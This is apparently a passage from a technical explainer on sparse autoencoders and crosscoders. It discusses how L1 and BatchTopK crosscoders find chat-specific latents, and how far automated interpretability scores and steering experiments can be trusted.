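Suppose f = 1, λ = 1 and a concept has a strength of 0.4 in the base model and 1 in the chat model. Shrinkage subtracts 0.5 from each strength, by the earlier one-latent calculation. The chat direction keeps a length of 0.5, while the base direction shrinks to zero. The concept then looks unique to the chat model even though the base model had it too. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

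The L1 penalty can also split one shared concept into two latents, which is called latent decoupling. Suppose the concept has the same strength in both models. One shared latent with activation f and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2λf. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent with the same activation each have a penalty of λf, so the total is the same and L1 does not favor the shared latent.

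With BatchTopK, the shared latent uses one place in the budget, while the pair uses two. BatchTopK ranks latents by f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖), so the shared latent also ranks higher than either member of the pair. It also has no penalty on decoder length, so nothing directly pushes a weak base direction to zero.

To test whether supposedly chat-only latents were absent from the base model, Minder and colleagues took each latent's chat direction and found the multiple β that best fitted the base activations:

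β = sum of f(d_chat · h) ÷ (‖d_chat‖² × sum of f²)

Here h is the base model's activation and both sums run over tokens. They also computed β for the chat model and divided the base model's β by it. A ratio near zero suggests that the concept is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near one suggests that it is equally present in both models. They then repeated the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error. A high ratio in the error points to complete shrinkage, because the base model's part of the concept is missing from the reconstruction. A high ratio in the reconstruction points to decoupling, because other latents reconstruct that part.

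Both crosscoders were trained on layer 13 with an L0 of about 100. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 apparently chat-only latents, many more than the BatchTopK one. But many of these 3,176 had reconstruction ratios in the same range as shared latents, and some had error ratios as high as about 0.5. L1 crosscoders that other researchers trained independently showed similar problems.

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the error ratios of chat-only latents were nearly zero, and their reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of shared latents. It found fewer apparently chat-only latents than the L1 crosscoder, but more that passed both tests. These included latents for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. The difference in decoder length also identified latents that helped explain how the two models' predictions differed in the BatchTopK crosscoder, but not in the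 L1 crosscoder.

Minder and colleagues say that BatchTopK substantially reduces the two problems, but they don't claim it eliminates them. Their comparison doesn't show that sharing the budget across tokens is necessary. Plain TopK also has no penalty on decoder length, and a decoupled concept would use two places in its budget too.

### What automated scores measure

For SAEBench's automated interpretability score, a language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a description of it. A language model then uses the description to predict which of 14 new texts activate the latent, where four do and ten are chosen at random. The raw accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline, because if none of the random texts activates the latent, answering "no" every time would be correct on ten of the 14, or 71%.

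Earlier work found that these automated judgements correlate with human ones, so they are useful for comparing thousands of latents. But a high score doesn't show that the language model learned the concept. Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy with random weights. The SAEs for the trained model had only slightly higher automated interpretability scores. A random network passes on information about its input, so a latent can respond to a recognisable word without representing anything the network has learned. Sparse probing and spurious correlation removal distinguished the two models much more clearly.

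A description can also be wrong even when the latent is useful. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but its automated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. A test on English text alone would not show whether a latent detects the concept or only the English words.

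Changing a latent and observing the model's output tests whether the latent's direction affects behaviour. Gao and colleagues found a profanity latent in a GPT-2 Small TopK SAE with 131,072 latents and k = 32. Setting it to negative values made the generated text much less profane, although the model still sometimes copied profanity from the prompt. This shows that the direction influences profanity, but other directions could have the same effect.
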